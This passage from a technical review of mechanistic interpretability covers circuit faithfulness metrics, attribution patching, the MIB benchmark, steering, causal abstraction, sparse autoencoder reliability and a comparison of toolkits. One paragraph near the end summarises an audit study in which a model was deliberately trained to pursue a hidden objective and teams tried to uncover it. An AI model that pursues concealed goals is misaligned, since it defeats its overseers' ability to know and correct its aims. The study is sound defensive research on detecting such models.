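The score also depends on whether one averages over prompts before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Computing each prompt's percentage first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher scores the second way on the real data. Scores varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero. The circuit is close to the model on average but differs from it on many individual prompts.

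This sensitivity would remain even with careful measurement, because the choice of ablation helps determine which connections count as part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit, whereas resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection doesn't count. Three search algorithms looked flawed when graded against the zero-ablation circuit, but all three recovered the resample-ablation circuit perfectly.

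A prompt set alone therefore doesn't define a circuit. For the running prompt, Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever determines that a name comes next, and mean ablation if that is taken as given. This is reasonable, but it means that two published circuits for "the same task" may explain different behaviours.

### Automated circuit discovery

Wang and colleagues found their circuit largely by hand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the patching. ACDC treats the model as a graph, with heads and feed-forward blocks as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. It works back from the output towards the input, replacing the activation on each edge with its corrupted value. If the output changes by less than a threshold, ACDC deletes the edge. The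 change is usually measured by the KL divergence from the full model's prediction. The paper claims only that ACDC recovers most of a known circuit, although Sawant and Krejčí write that it rediscovered complete circuits.

ACDC needs a run for every edge, which becomes expensive in large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from a gradient:

$$m(\text{patched}) - m(\text{clean}) \approx (a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

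where $a$ is an activation, $m$ is the measure of the output, and the gradient comes from the clean run. According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, the whole calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Edge attribution patching, which *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) describes, scores every edge this way and keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores.

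The shortcut assumes that the output changes roughly linearly between the clean and corrupted values. It fails where the response has levelled off, just as a plain gradient does for input tokens. It also can't use KL divergence from the clean output, because that divergence is at its minimum in the clean run, so every gradient there is zero. Following integrated gradients, a later version averages the gradient over several steps between the two inputs, which requires more passes.

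### The MIB comparison

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), is designed for comparing such methods under fixed conditions. It covers indirect object identification, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Every prompt has a fixed counterfactual partner, and a private test set contains names that don't appear in the public data.

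The benchmark scores a method on a series of circuits, from 0.1% of the model's edges up to all of them. Faithfulness $f$ is 0 if a circuit does no better than a fully ablated model and 1 if it matches the full model's logit difference. With $C_k$ for the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges, the two summary scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

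CPR rewards circuits that do the task well, and CMD penalises any departure from the full model. A method whose circuits all reached $f = 1.2$ would have a CPR of 1.2 and a CMD of 0.2. Its circuits could exceed the full model's performance by leaving out heads that work against the right answer, but this would make them less accurate descriptions of the model.

In the original comparison, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients over the inputs did best on average. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports later entries from a competition in which three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods (a hybrid ensemble). Another discarded edges whose scores changed sign between resamples of the data and chose the rest by constrained optimisation.

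| Method (CMD, lower is better) | Name task, GPT-2 | Name task, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching, whole nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| The same, integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Hybrid ensemble (2025 entry) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
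| Stable-edge selection (2025 entry) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Surprisingly, exact patching does worse than its own approximation on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues point out that they ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and that it scores each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges at once. Exact patching also did badly on a model trained to contain a known circuit. Its AUROC for identifying the true edges was 0.28, compared with 0.44 for random scores and 0.81 for the best gradient method.

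The 2025 entries improved some scores, but none was best overall. The hybrid ensemble had the best CPR for the name task on GPT-2 (2.43, against 1.85 for integrated gradients over inputs), while stable-edge selection was generally stronger on CMD. But on multiple choice with Llama-3.1, stable-edge selection had a CMD of 0.45, far worse than the 0.09 of plain edge attribution patching. A third entry, which scores complete paths from input to output, reached 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.57 on Qwen. Many cells in the results table are empty, and Arad and colleagues did not compare running times.

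MIB makes comparisons between methods much fairer, but Miller and colleagues' argument still applies to it. MIB tests circuits with resample ablation, and methods that also use resample ablation to find circuits score better, as Mueller and colleagues expected. On GPT-2, edge attribution patching has a CMD of 0.03 with counterfactual values and 0.29 with averages (lower is better). The ranking therefore holds for the task as defined by resample ablation, on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

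### Steering vectors

Heads and feed-forward blocks are convenient units, but a model may represent a concept as a direction spread over many neurons. The simplest way to find a candidate is to subtract one average activation from another:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h(x) - \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x \in Q} h(x)$$

Here $P$ might be a set of polite texts and $Q$ a set of blunt ones, with $h(x)$ the residual stream at a chosen layer and position. Steering replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ during a run, where the user picks the strength $\alpha$. The vector $v$ includes every systematic difference between the sets, so if the polite texts are also longer, $v$ may carry length as well as politeness.

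Unlike patching, steering adds the same amount to an activation regardless of its current value. If activations average 3 along the steering direction for polite texts and 1 for blunt ones, adding the difference to an activation already at 3 moves it to 5, a value the model may never produce without steering. A change in the output shows that the direction can influence the model, but doesn't show that the model normally uses it.

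### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction makes precise what a mechanistic explanation claims. The researcher writes a simple causal model $\mathcal{H}$ of the task, with named variables, and matches a variable $X$ to features $\Pi$ inside the network $\mathcal{N}$. The explanation holds to the extent that intervening on $X$ in $\mathcal{H}$ has the same result as making the matching intervention on $\Pi$ in $\mathcal{N}$.

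In MIB's example, $\mathcal{H}$ adds two-digit numbers and has a variable for the carried one. The base input is 17 + 25, which carries a one, and the counterfactual is 30 + 47, which doesn't. Setting the carry in $\mathcal{H}$ to its value from the second sum changes the answer from 42 to 32. The researcher then runs the network on 17 + 25 with $\Pi$ set to its values from 30 + 47. If the network also answers 32, this pair supports the match. Over a set $D$ of base inputs $b$ and counterfactuals $c$, the score is the share of agreements:

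$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow X(c)}(b) = \mathcal{N}_{\Pi \leftarrow \Pi(c)}(b)\big]$$

IIA stands for interchange intervention accuracy, where "interchange intervention" is another name for activation patching. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the best $\Pi$ by training a rotation of the activation space to increase IIA.

DAS did best overall in MIB's original comparison. For the position of the right answer in multiple-choice questions, it averaged 77% across Gemma-2's layers and reached 93% in the best layer. Selected sparse autoencoder features averaged 51%, and selected raw dimensions averaged 63%. For the carried 1 in addition problems, DAS scored only 54% on Llama-3.1 and 31% on Gemma-2. Mueller and colleagues say these models may have no such variable, or may store it in a form that a linear method can't find.

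One team in the 2025 competition added non-linear functions to DAS. On Llama-3.1, the simpler version of its method raised the average score for a city's continent from 75% to 84%. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't contain. Probes that memorise random tags have long had the same problem, and interventions don't remove it if the tool that chooses the direction has been trained on the answers.

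### Directions that work for the wrong reason

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that even a linear search can mislead. To patch along a single direction $v$ (a vector of length one) from prompt $A$ into prompt $B$, the experimenter computes

$$h_B' = h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v$$

Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden units, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The output is always $x$, and it comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit varies with $x$ but has no connection to the output. The second is connected but "dormant", because it is always 0.

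Suppose we patch from input 3 into input 1 along an equal mix of the first two units. The first unit differs by 2 between the runs, and the patch splits that difference equally between the two units, giving hidden values of $(2, 1, 1)$. The output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as for input 3. An experimenter would conclude that the direction carries $x$, although neither unit affects the output in a normal run.

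Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first, and measured the share of the logit difference that a patch removed. Patching the whole feed-forward block in layer 8 did not reduce the difference (−8%), but patching one direction inside it removed 46.7%. The block projects 3,072 neurons down to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations can't affect its output. When they removed that disconnected part from the direction, the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, with 140.7% before the same check and 127.5% after it.

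In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They attribute the practical cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The toy network partly supports the objection, since Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden layer turns the misleading direction into the one that carries the signal. The distinction there therefore depends on the choice of coordinates. Makelov and colleagues reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components.

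Alternatively, the feed-forward block may hold the information twice, in two directions that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, because their argument predicts a similar direction in every feed-forward block between two components that pass a feature along. Their check is useful either way. The patch alone is poor evidence that the model uses a direction if that direction has a much larger effect than the whole block that contains it, or loses most of its effect without its disconnected part.

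## Splitting activations into features: what sparse autoencoders assume

Probes, steering vectors and distributed alignment search start from a concept that a researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder instead learns thousands of directions from unlabelled activations, but these are not necessarily the directions the model uses.

### Why single neurons respond to unrelated things

Many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things, which makes them inconvenient units of analysis. Sawant and Krejčí give the usual explanation, superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

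Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Suppose a model stores three concepts (legal text, Korean and cooking) as three directions at 120 degrees to each other:

$$(1,\,0) \qquad \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right) \qquad \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The first neuron changes with all three concepts, so no single label fits it. Projecting the activation onto the three directions can still show which concept is present. If only legal text is present, the projections are 1, −½ and −½, and setting negative values to zero leaves only the value for legal text. If two concepts are present, the projection for each is ½ instead of 1. If all three are present, the directions cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts occur at once.

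### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a longer list of feature strengths $z$, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard form:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of directions. For GPT-2 small, $x$ has 768 numbers, and $z$ might have 16,384. Training minimises

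$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the total strength of the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

The second term also distorts the features that remain. Suppose one feature is active with a true strength of 3. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss $(3 - z)^2 + z$ is smallest at $z = 2.5$, so the learned strength is too low. Two popular variants avoid this by controlling the number of active features directly. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU learns a threshold $\theta$ for each feature and leaves values above it unchanged:

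$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(v) = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } v \ge \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Given the values 5, 3, 0.4 and 0.2, TopK with $k = 2$ keeps the first two, while JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.3 keeps the first three. The number of active features can therefore vary from token to token with JumpReLU but not with TopK. A third variant, Matryoshka, trains nested groups of features, so a small group has to give a usable reconstruction on its own, and the larger groups add detail.

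No variant reconstructs activations perfectly. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained TopK autoencoders with 64 active features on layer 7 of GPT-2, which explained 89% of the variance. The features don't capture the other 11%, which may still affect the model's behavior.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An autoencoder describes what is present at one point in the model, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder has a similar encoder and decoder, but it learns to predict a feed-forward block's output from the block's input, so its features can stand in for the block. In an example from Sawant and Krejčí, a feature for Michael Jordan in one layer and a feature for sport in another together activate a later feature for talk about basketball.

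An attribution graph traces such steps for a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), using cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones. The construction goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its attention weights and normalisation factors.
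2. Replace each feed-forward block with transcoder features, plus an error term equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong. The output then matches the original model exactly.
3. Hold the attention weights, normalisation factors and error terms fixed. Each feature's input is now a linear function of earlier features, so the contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is $z_s\,w_{s \to t}$, where $w_{s \to t}$ is a fixed weight for this prompt.
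4. Remove the features and connections that contribute little to the output.

The error terms measure what the graph leaves unexplained. Suppose a feature receives 7 units of input from earlier features and 3 from error terms. Then 30% of its input is unexplained and can't be traced further back. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

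Attribution graphs also treat attention weights as fixed, which is a less visible gap. A graph of the running prompt would therefore not show why the name mover heads attend to "Mary" and not to "John", which is the main thing to explain in this task.

### How features get their labels

Because there are thousands of features, researchers use a language model to label them. The model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short description. Researchers then score the description by how accurately a language model can use it to predict which passages in a new set activate the feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used 100 passages that activated each feature and 100 that didn't, so guessing would be right about half the time. The average score was 0.72, and only a quarter of the descriptions scored above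 0.8.

This procedure tests whether a label predicts when a feature is active, but not what the feature does to the output. Labels that are too broad can also score well, because random comparison passages are easy to rule out. For example, "legal citations" could score well for a feature that responds only to abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, because few random passages contain any citations.

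Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language, and the feature labels could still get high scores. The features presumably picked up patterns in the text itself, since different tokens produce different activations even in a random network.

### From a labelled feature to a claim about the model

Calling a feature "the model's concept of X" assumes that activations are sparse sums of directions. Paulo and Belrose cite research suggesting that some features are irreducibly non-linear. If so, no list of single directions would capture those features.

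The claim also assumes that the training objective favours the directions the model uses, although it rewards only accurate reconstruction from few features. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could use a separate one for every activation. It would then reconstruct each activation perfectly from a single feature, but the features would explain nothing.

In practice, a sparse autoencoder can learn a general feature that fails to activate in some specific cases, which researchers call feature absorption. A pig is a mammal, so a text about pigs should activate features for both. But the autoencoder can use one active feature instead of two by learning "pig" and "mammal, except pig". A feature labelled "starts with S" can respond to 95% of such words and miss the other 5% for no apparent reason. The label is wrong for the missed words, and a user has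 no reason to check them. This undermines a third assumption, that a label covers everything the feature does.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) separated the first assumption from the second by using synthetic activations. These were built from known directions (16,384 in the standard version), which made the first assumption true by construction. Autoencoders trained on them still had problems seen with real models, including poor results on probing tasks and a mismatch between reconstruction and feature quality. Matching Pursuit autoencoders improved their reconstruction by using the overlap between directions, without learning the true features. Non-linear concepts can't fully explain these failures in real models, because the synthetic data had none.

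### Different seeds, different features

If training recovered the model's own features, two autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights should learn roughly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order. They matched features between the two autoencoders by encoder vector and by decoder vector, and counted a feature as shared if both vectors matched the same counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

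For a feed-forward block in Pythia 160M, with about 32,000 features, 42% were shared between two runs. For a feed-forward block in Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, only 30% were shared. Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of features appeared in just one. Some of these had good labels. The feature for country names in court citations scored 0.865, but its nearest match in the other run was an unrelated feature for characters inside longer words. Any single run therefore misses features that people could interpret.

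Paulo and Belrose also learned that Google DeepMind used the same seed for every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, its widely used collection for the Gemma 2 models. Earlier work had matched features between neighbouring layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think the shared seed probably made this matching easier.

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale, with 96 TopK autoencoders for layer 7 of GPT-2, and compared only the decoder directions. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The table compares autoencoders with about the same number of active features.

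| Type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with the $\lambda$ penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK (nested sizes) | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The plain ReLU version is the most repeatable but the worst at reconstruction, so researchers who choose an autoencoder by reconstruction alone may be choosing a less stable one. More training doesn't fully solve the problem, as the unstable share for TopK levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

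The larger study also found that unstable features contribute less than stable ones. Removing them barely affected reconstruction or next-token prediction, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are less active. Of the labels for unstable features, 38.9% mentioned word fragments, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

Although individual unstable features rarely recur, together they span a similar region of the activation space in every run, so they aren't pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the plane but not the original 20 directions, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane. The researchers acknowledge that this may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

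These results weaken the original finding but don't reverse it. A feature that recurs across seeds is more likely to reflect something in the model. The test also identifies the random GPT-2, which the label scores fail to do, because almost all of that model's stable features disappear. But a feature can recur because it describes the data efficiently, so the test doesn't show that the model uses it.

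### SAEBench and its audit

Researchers have usually compared autoencoders by how well they reconstruct activations with a given number of active features. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to test whether reconstruction quality predicts anything useful. They trained over 200 autoencoders of seven types, mostly on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, and scored them on eight measures. One of these, RAVEL, changes features to make the model place Paris in Japan and checks whether it still gives French as the language of Paris. Another, targeted probe perturbation, removes the features tied to one class, such as a profession, and checks whether classifiers for other classes still work.

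Autoencoders that reconstructed better did not reliably do better on the other measures. Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed slightly worse than TopK, but did best on five of the eight measures at typical levels of sparsity. Increasing autoencoder size improved reconstruction and label scores but worsened absorption for every type, though only slightly for Matryoshka.

Some of the measures have since turned out to be unreliable. Chanin (2026), who also co-wrote SAEBench, audited six of them in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and recommends dropping targeted probe perturbation and a related measure, spurious correlation removal. Scores on both fell during training when the test removed 500 features, which would imply that training makes an autoencoder worse. These are two of the five measures on which Matryoshka did best, so only absorption, RAVEL and probing still support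 its lead.

The other measures separate very different designs better than similar ones. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 scores differed between the variants by clearly more than chance would explain. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. Many papers on new autoencoders report similarly small gains, and a single training run often can't show that such a gain is real.

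### Comparison with simpler methods

SAEBench mainly compares autoencoders with each other. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them with other ways of detecting a concept in text and steering a model towards it. For each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models, it used 500 concepts taken from the labels of Gemma Scope features, so every concept had a feature that supposedly matched it. The supervised methods had 144 generated examples per concept. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any of them is low.

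| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | n/a | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
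| Word counts | 0.914 | n/a |

Wu and colleagues partly blame poor automatic labels, and the detection results in the table support this. Using the labelled examples to choose a feature raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, which is still only within 0.003 of the score of a classifier that just counts words. Choosing features this way did not improve steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer what they call a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*. They matched Gemma Scope features to the tags users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature gets the tag "baseball" if it is active mainly in posts with that tag. They kept the 50 best matches per site and tuned the steering strength separately for each one. On several sites, the features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

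This is good evidence that some features have the effect their labels suggest. Removing the step that selected features by their effect on the output made little difference, so features chosen only for what they respond to could also steer the model towards it. But the comparison with LoRA is uneven, because AxBench tests methods on a fixed list of concepts, whereas this pipeline keeps the concepts that its features match best. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels, which suggests that they were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" and see more use for it in research than in products.

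Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether autoencoder features improve probing, a task where they should have an advantage. If a feature already corresponds to a concept, a probe should need fewer examples to learn that concept from features than from raw activations. They collected 113 yes/no classification datasets and simulated a practitioner who chooses among five standard methods for probing Gemma-2-9B. The practitioner picks the method that does best on validation data, and the researchers measured how well it did on test data. They then repeated the process with probes on autoencoder features added to the options.

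With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked the autoencoder for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. Having the autoencoder as an option also didn't help on average with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. In two direct comparisons with logistic regression, an autoencoder probe did no better when the training data contained wrong labels, and it often did worse when the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for example in language. This design is fairer than picking the best of many autoencoders after seeing the test results, and nothing published in 2026 that bears on probing overturns these results. Chanin's audit found the measure based on these datasets to be the most reliable of those it tested.

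Better autoencoders could still change these results. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, with autoencoders and transcoders for Gemma 3 models of 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The 2026 tests by Chanin and by Jørgensen and Hansen used Gemma 2, so they don't show whether Gemma Scope 2 does better.

### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can fairly object that these comparisons use concepts someone had already named. Anyone with labelled examples of a concept can train a probe for it, but sparse autoencoders are meant for cases where nobody knows what to look for.

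The best evidence that features are useful comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three did, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders, adversarial prompting and searches of the training data. Because the teams had several techniques available, the result shows that features can help an audit but not how much they add. Kantamneni and colleagues cite other promising cases, in which features helped remove bias from a classifier and identify undesirable features that a preference model had learned. They note that each of these studies examined a single example and that the baselines varied in rigour.

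They also looked for this advantage in their own data. Features seemed useful for spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality datasets, but simpler methods achieved similar results. This weakens the defence of features for examining datasets, though auditing a model for hidden aims is a different problem.

Seed instability also affects audits. An auditor who finds a suspicious feature can test it by intervening on the model, even if another run might have missed it. They learn much less from finding nothing, because each run omits some interpretable features. Combining runs may help. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, and built a new autoencoder from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary autoencoder. But selecting for recurrence could discard a rare feature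 that an auditor would want to see.

### SAELens, Sparsify, Delphi and circuit-tracer

Four libraries cover different parts of this work. SAELens trains sparse autoencoders, loads ones that others have released, and measures their reconstruction and sparsity. Sparsify, from the research group EleutherAI, trains TopK autoencoders and transcoders. Delphi, also from EleutherAI, works on existing features. It collects passages that activate them, has a language model write labels, and scores those labels. Circuit-tracer takes a model with trained transcoders, builds attribution graphs for a user's prompts, and lets the user change features to test a graph.

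In a table for their own library, Interpreto, Poché and colleagues list SAELens and Sparsify as learning features but not interpreting them, and Delphi as doing the reverse. A researcher who starts with only a language model therefore needs at least two of these libraries to get labelled features. Researchers who train features can repeat the run with another seed to see which ones recur. Labelling a single released set with Delphi gives a score for every label but no indication of which features would recur.

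## Coverage: which operations and which models the toolkits support

Whether a toolkit can run a given experiment depends on four kinds of coverage: operations, architectures, model size and access. Operations are what the toolkit can do, such as recording or patching activations, and architectures are the model designs on which it can do them. Model size determines how much memory a run needs. Access is the user's ability to reach the model's internals, on their own machine or someone else's. Good coverage of one kind doesn't guarantee good coverage of the others. For example, Interpreto can learn features from T5, an encoder-decoder model, but its attribution methods don't cover text that T5 generates.

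### Four published comparisons

The Murano, Interpreto and TDHook developers have published four comparison tables in total. In each table, the developers' own tool does well.

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared Murano with seven other systems on seven operations: recording, attribution, patching, attention analysis, steering, sparse autoencoder analysis and probing. They checked publications and public documentation in August 2026. They gave a tick where they found a directly documented interface, a circle where users have to supply their own code or add a companion package, and a cross where they found no support. Murano has seven ticks. TransformerLens, nnterp, pyvene and Neuronpedia have four each, and nnsight, SAELens and EasyEdit2 have two each.

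The marks record documentation rather than quality, and they don't closely track effort. The nnsight library has a circle for steering, where one experiment took 14 statements of code against Murano's 10, and a tick for patching, where a sweep over attention heads took 35 against Murano's 17. Bayat Makou and colleagues made these counts themselves, leaving out imports and shared setup, and they don't claim that the counts measure usability. Wrapping another library can also turn a circle into a tick. TransformerLens has a circle for autoencoders because its users need SAELens alongside it. Murano has a tick, although it also relies on SAELens, which it installs as an optional extra.

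Poché and colleagues compare Interpreto with other libraries in two tables. The first covers the steps that lead to labelled features: splitting the model to collect activations, learning features, interpreting them, and estimating how much each contributes to the output. It also covers metrics, installation and documentation. The second compares attribution libraries on classification, text generation, faithfulness metrics, simple visualisation, and the choice between tokens, words and sentences. Only Interpreto gets full marks in both tables. Captum and SHAP support both classification and generation, ferret only classification, and Inseq only generation.

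Poupart (2025), in *TDHook*, compares the general PyTorch library of that name with six others, using features he says he selected to highlight its strengths. One column records support for TensorDict, the data structure on which TDHook is built, but most users of language models don't need TensorDict. Captum leads in another column, with over 35 ready-made methods compared with over 25 in TDHook.

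When a toolkit's developers compile a comparison table, bias is more likely to affect which columns and rival toolkits they include than whether the individual entries are correct. Murano's table has no column for scoring input tokens and omits Captum and Interpreto, which both do this. Interpreto's tables have no column for patching. None of the four comparisons includes ICX360 or circuit-tracer.

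### Where the tables disagree

Poché and colleagues put nnterp in the same row as nnsight and TransformerLens and credit all three with splitting but no later step of the feature pipeline. Bayat Makou and colleagues credit nnterp with recording, attribution, patching and steering. Both assessments can be right. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes built-in functions for the logit lens, for Patchscopes (which insert an activation from one prompt into another) and for steering. The last two are probably why nnterp is credited with patching and steering. None of these functions learns or labels features, so none counts as a step in Interpreto's pipeline.

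The word "attribution" is similarly confusing. In Murano's table it means estimating what individual heads and feed-forward blocks contribute to an output, while in Interpreto's it means scoring the input. A reader who wants token scores and uses Murano's attribution column to pick a tool will choose the wrong kind of library.

The entries for TransformerLens are harder to reconcile. Poupart lists it as having no "get-set" interface for interventions and no ready-to-use methods, while Bayat Makou and colleagues mark it as supporting patching. Part of the difference is programming style. With a get-set interface, the user requests an activation or assigns it a new value, whereas a TransformerLens user attaches a function that replaces it, but both allow the same experiment. Poupart's count of zero methods still looks too low, because TransformerLens includes a module for systematic patching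 sweeps. Poupart may be counting only complete explanation methods, such as integrated gradients.

Murano's table lists SAELens as supporting recording, but Interpreto's table lists it as not supporting splitting. SAELens may count as supporting recording because it has to run a model and collect its activations to train an autoencoder. Splitting, as Interpreto defines it, divides the model at a chosen layer so that the user can also study how the later layers turn features into an output.

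At least one mark seems too strict. Bayat Makou and colleagues give nnterp a circle rather than a tick for attention analysis, but Dumas describes a property that lets users read and set a layer's attention probabilities. The feature doesn't work on every model and depends on details of the underlying code, which may explain the lower mark.

### A combined table of operations

The table below merges these comparisons under one set of rules:

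- "Yes" means a ready interface, "Code" means that the user needs their own code or a companion package, and "No" means that a comparison found no support.
- A dash means that the sources don't settle the matter. It is not a "No".
- An asterisk marks an entry that comes from the text of a paper and not from a comparison table.
- The "Record" column uses Murano's entries where they exist and Interpreto's entries for splitting elsewhere. It says "Disputed" where the two conflict.
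- Poupart's columns for get-set interfaces and number of methods don't count, because they measure something other than whether an operation is possible.

| Tool | Score inputs | Record | Patch | Steer | Probe | Use features | Learn features | Label features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | Yes | – | No* | No* | – | – | No* | – |
| SHAP, ferret, Inseq | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
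| Interpreto | Yes | Yes | – | – | No* | Yes* | Yes | Yes |
| TDHook | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* | – | Yes* | – | – | – |
| TransformerLens | – | Yes | Yes | Code | Code | Code | No | No |
| nnsight | – | Yes | Yes | Code | Code | Code | No | No |
| nnterp | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Code | Code | No | No |
| pyvene | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Code | Yes | – | – |
| Murano | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes* |
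| EasyEdit2 | – | Code | No | Yes | No | Yes | – | – |
| SAELens | – | Disputed | Code | Code | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sparsify | – | No | – | – | – | – | Yes | No |
| Delphi | – | No | – | – | – | – | No | Yes |
| Neuronpedia | – | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The table leaves out SAEBench, which is a benchmark, and SAE-Vis, which displays features. It also leaves out Overcomplete and ViT-Prisma, which come from work on vision, and zennit, which specialises in one family of attribution methods.

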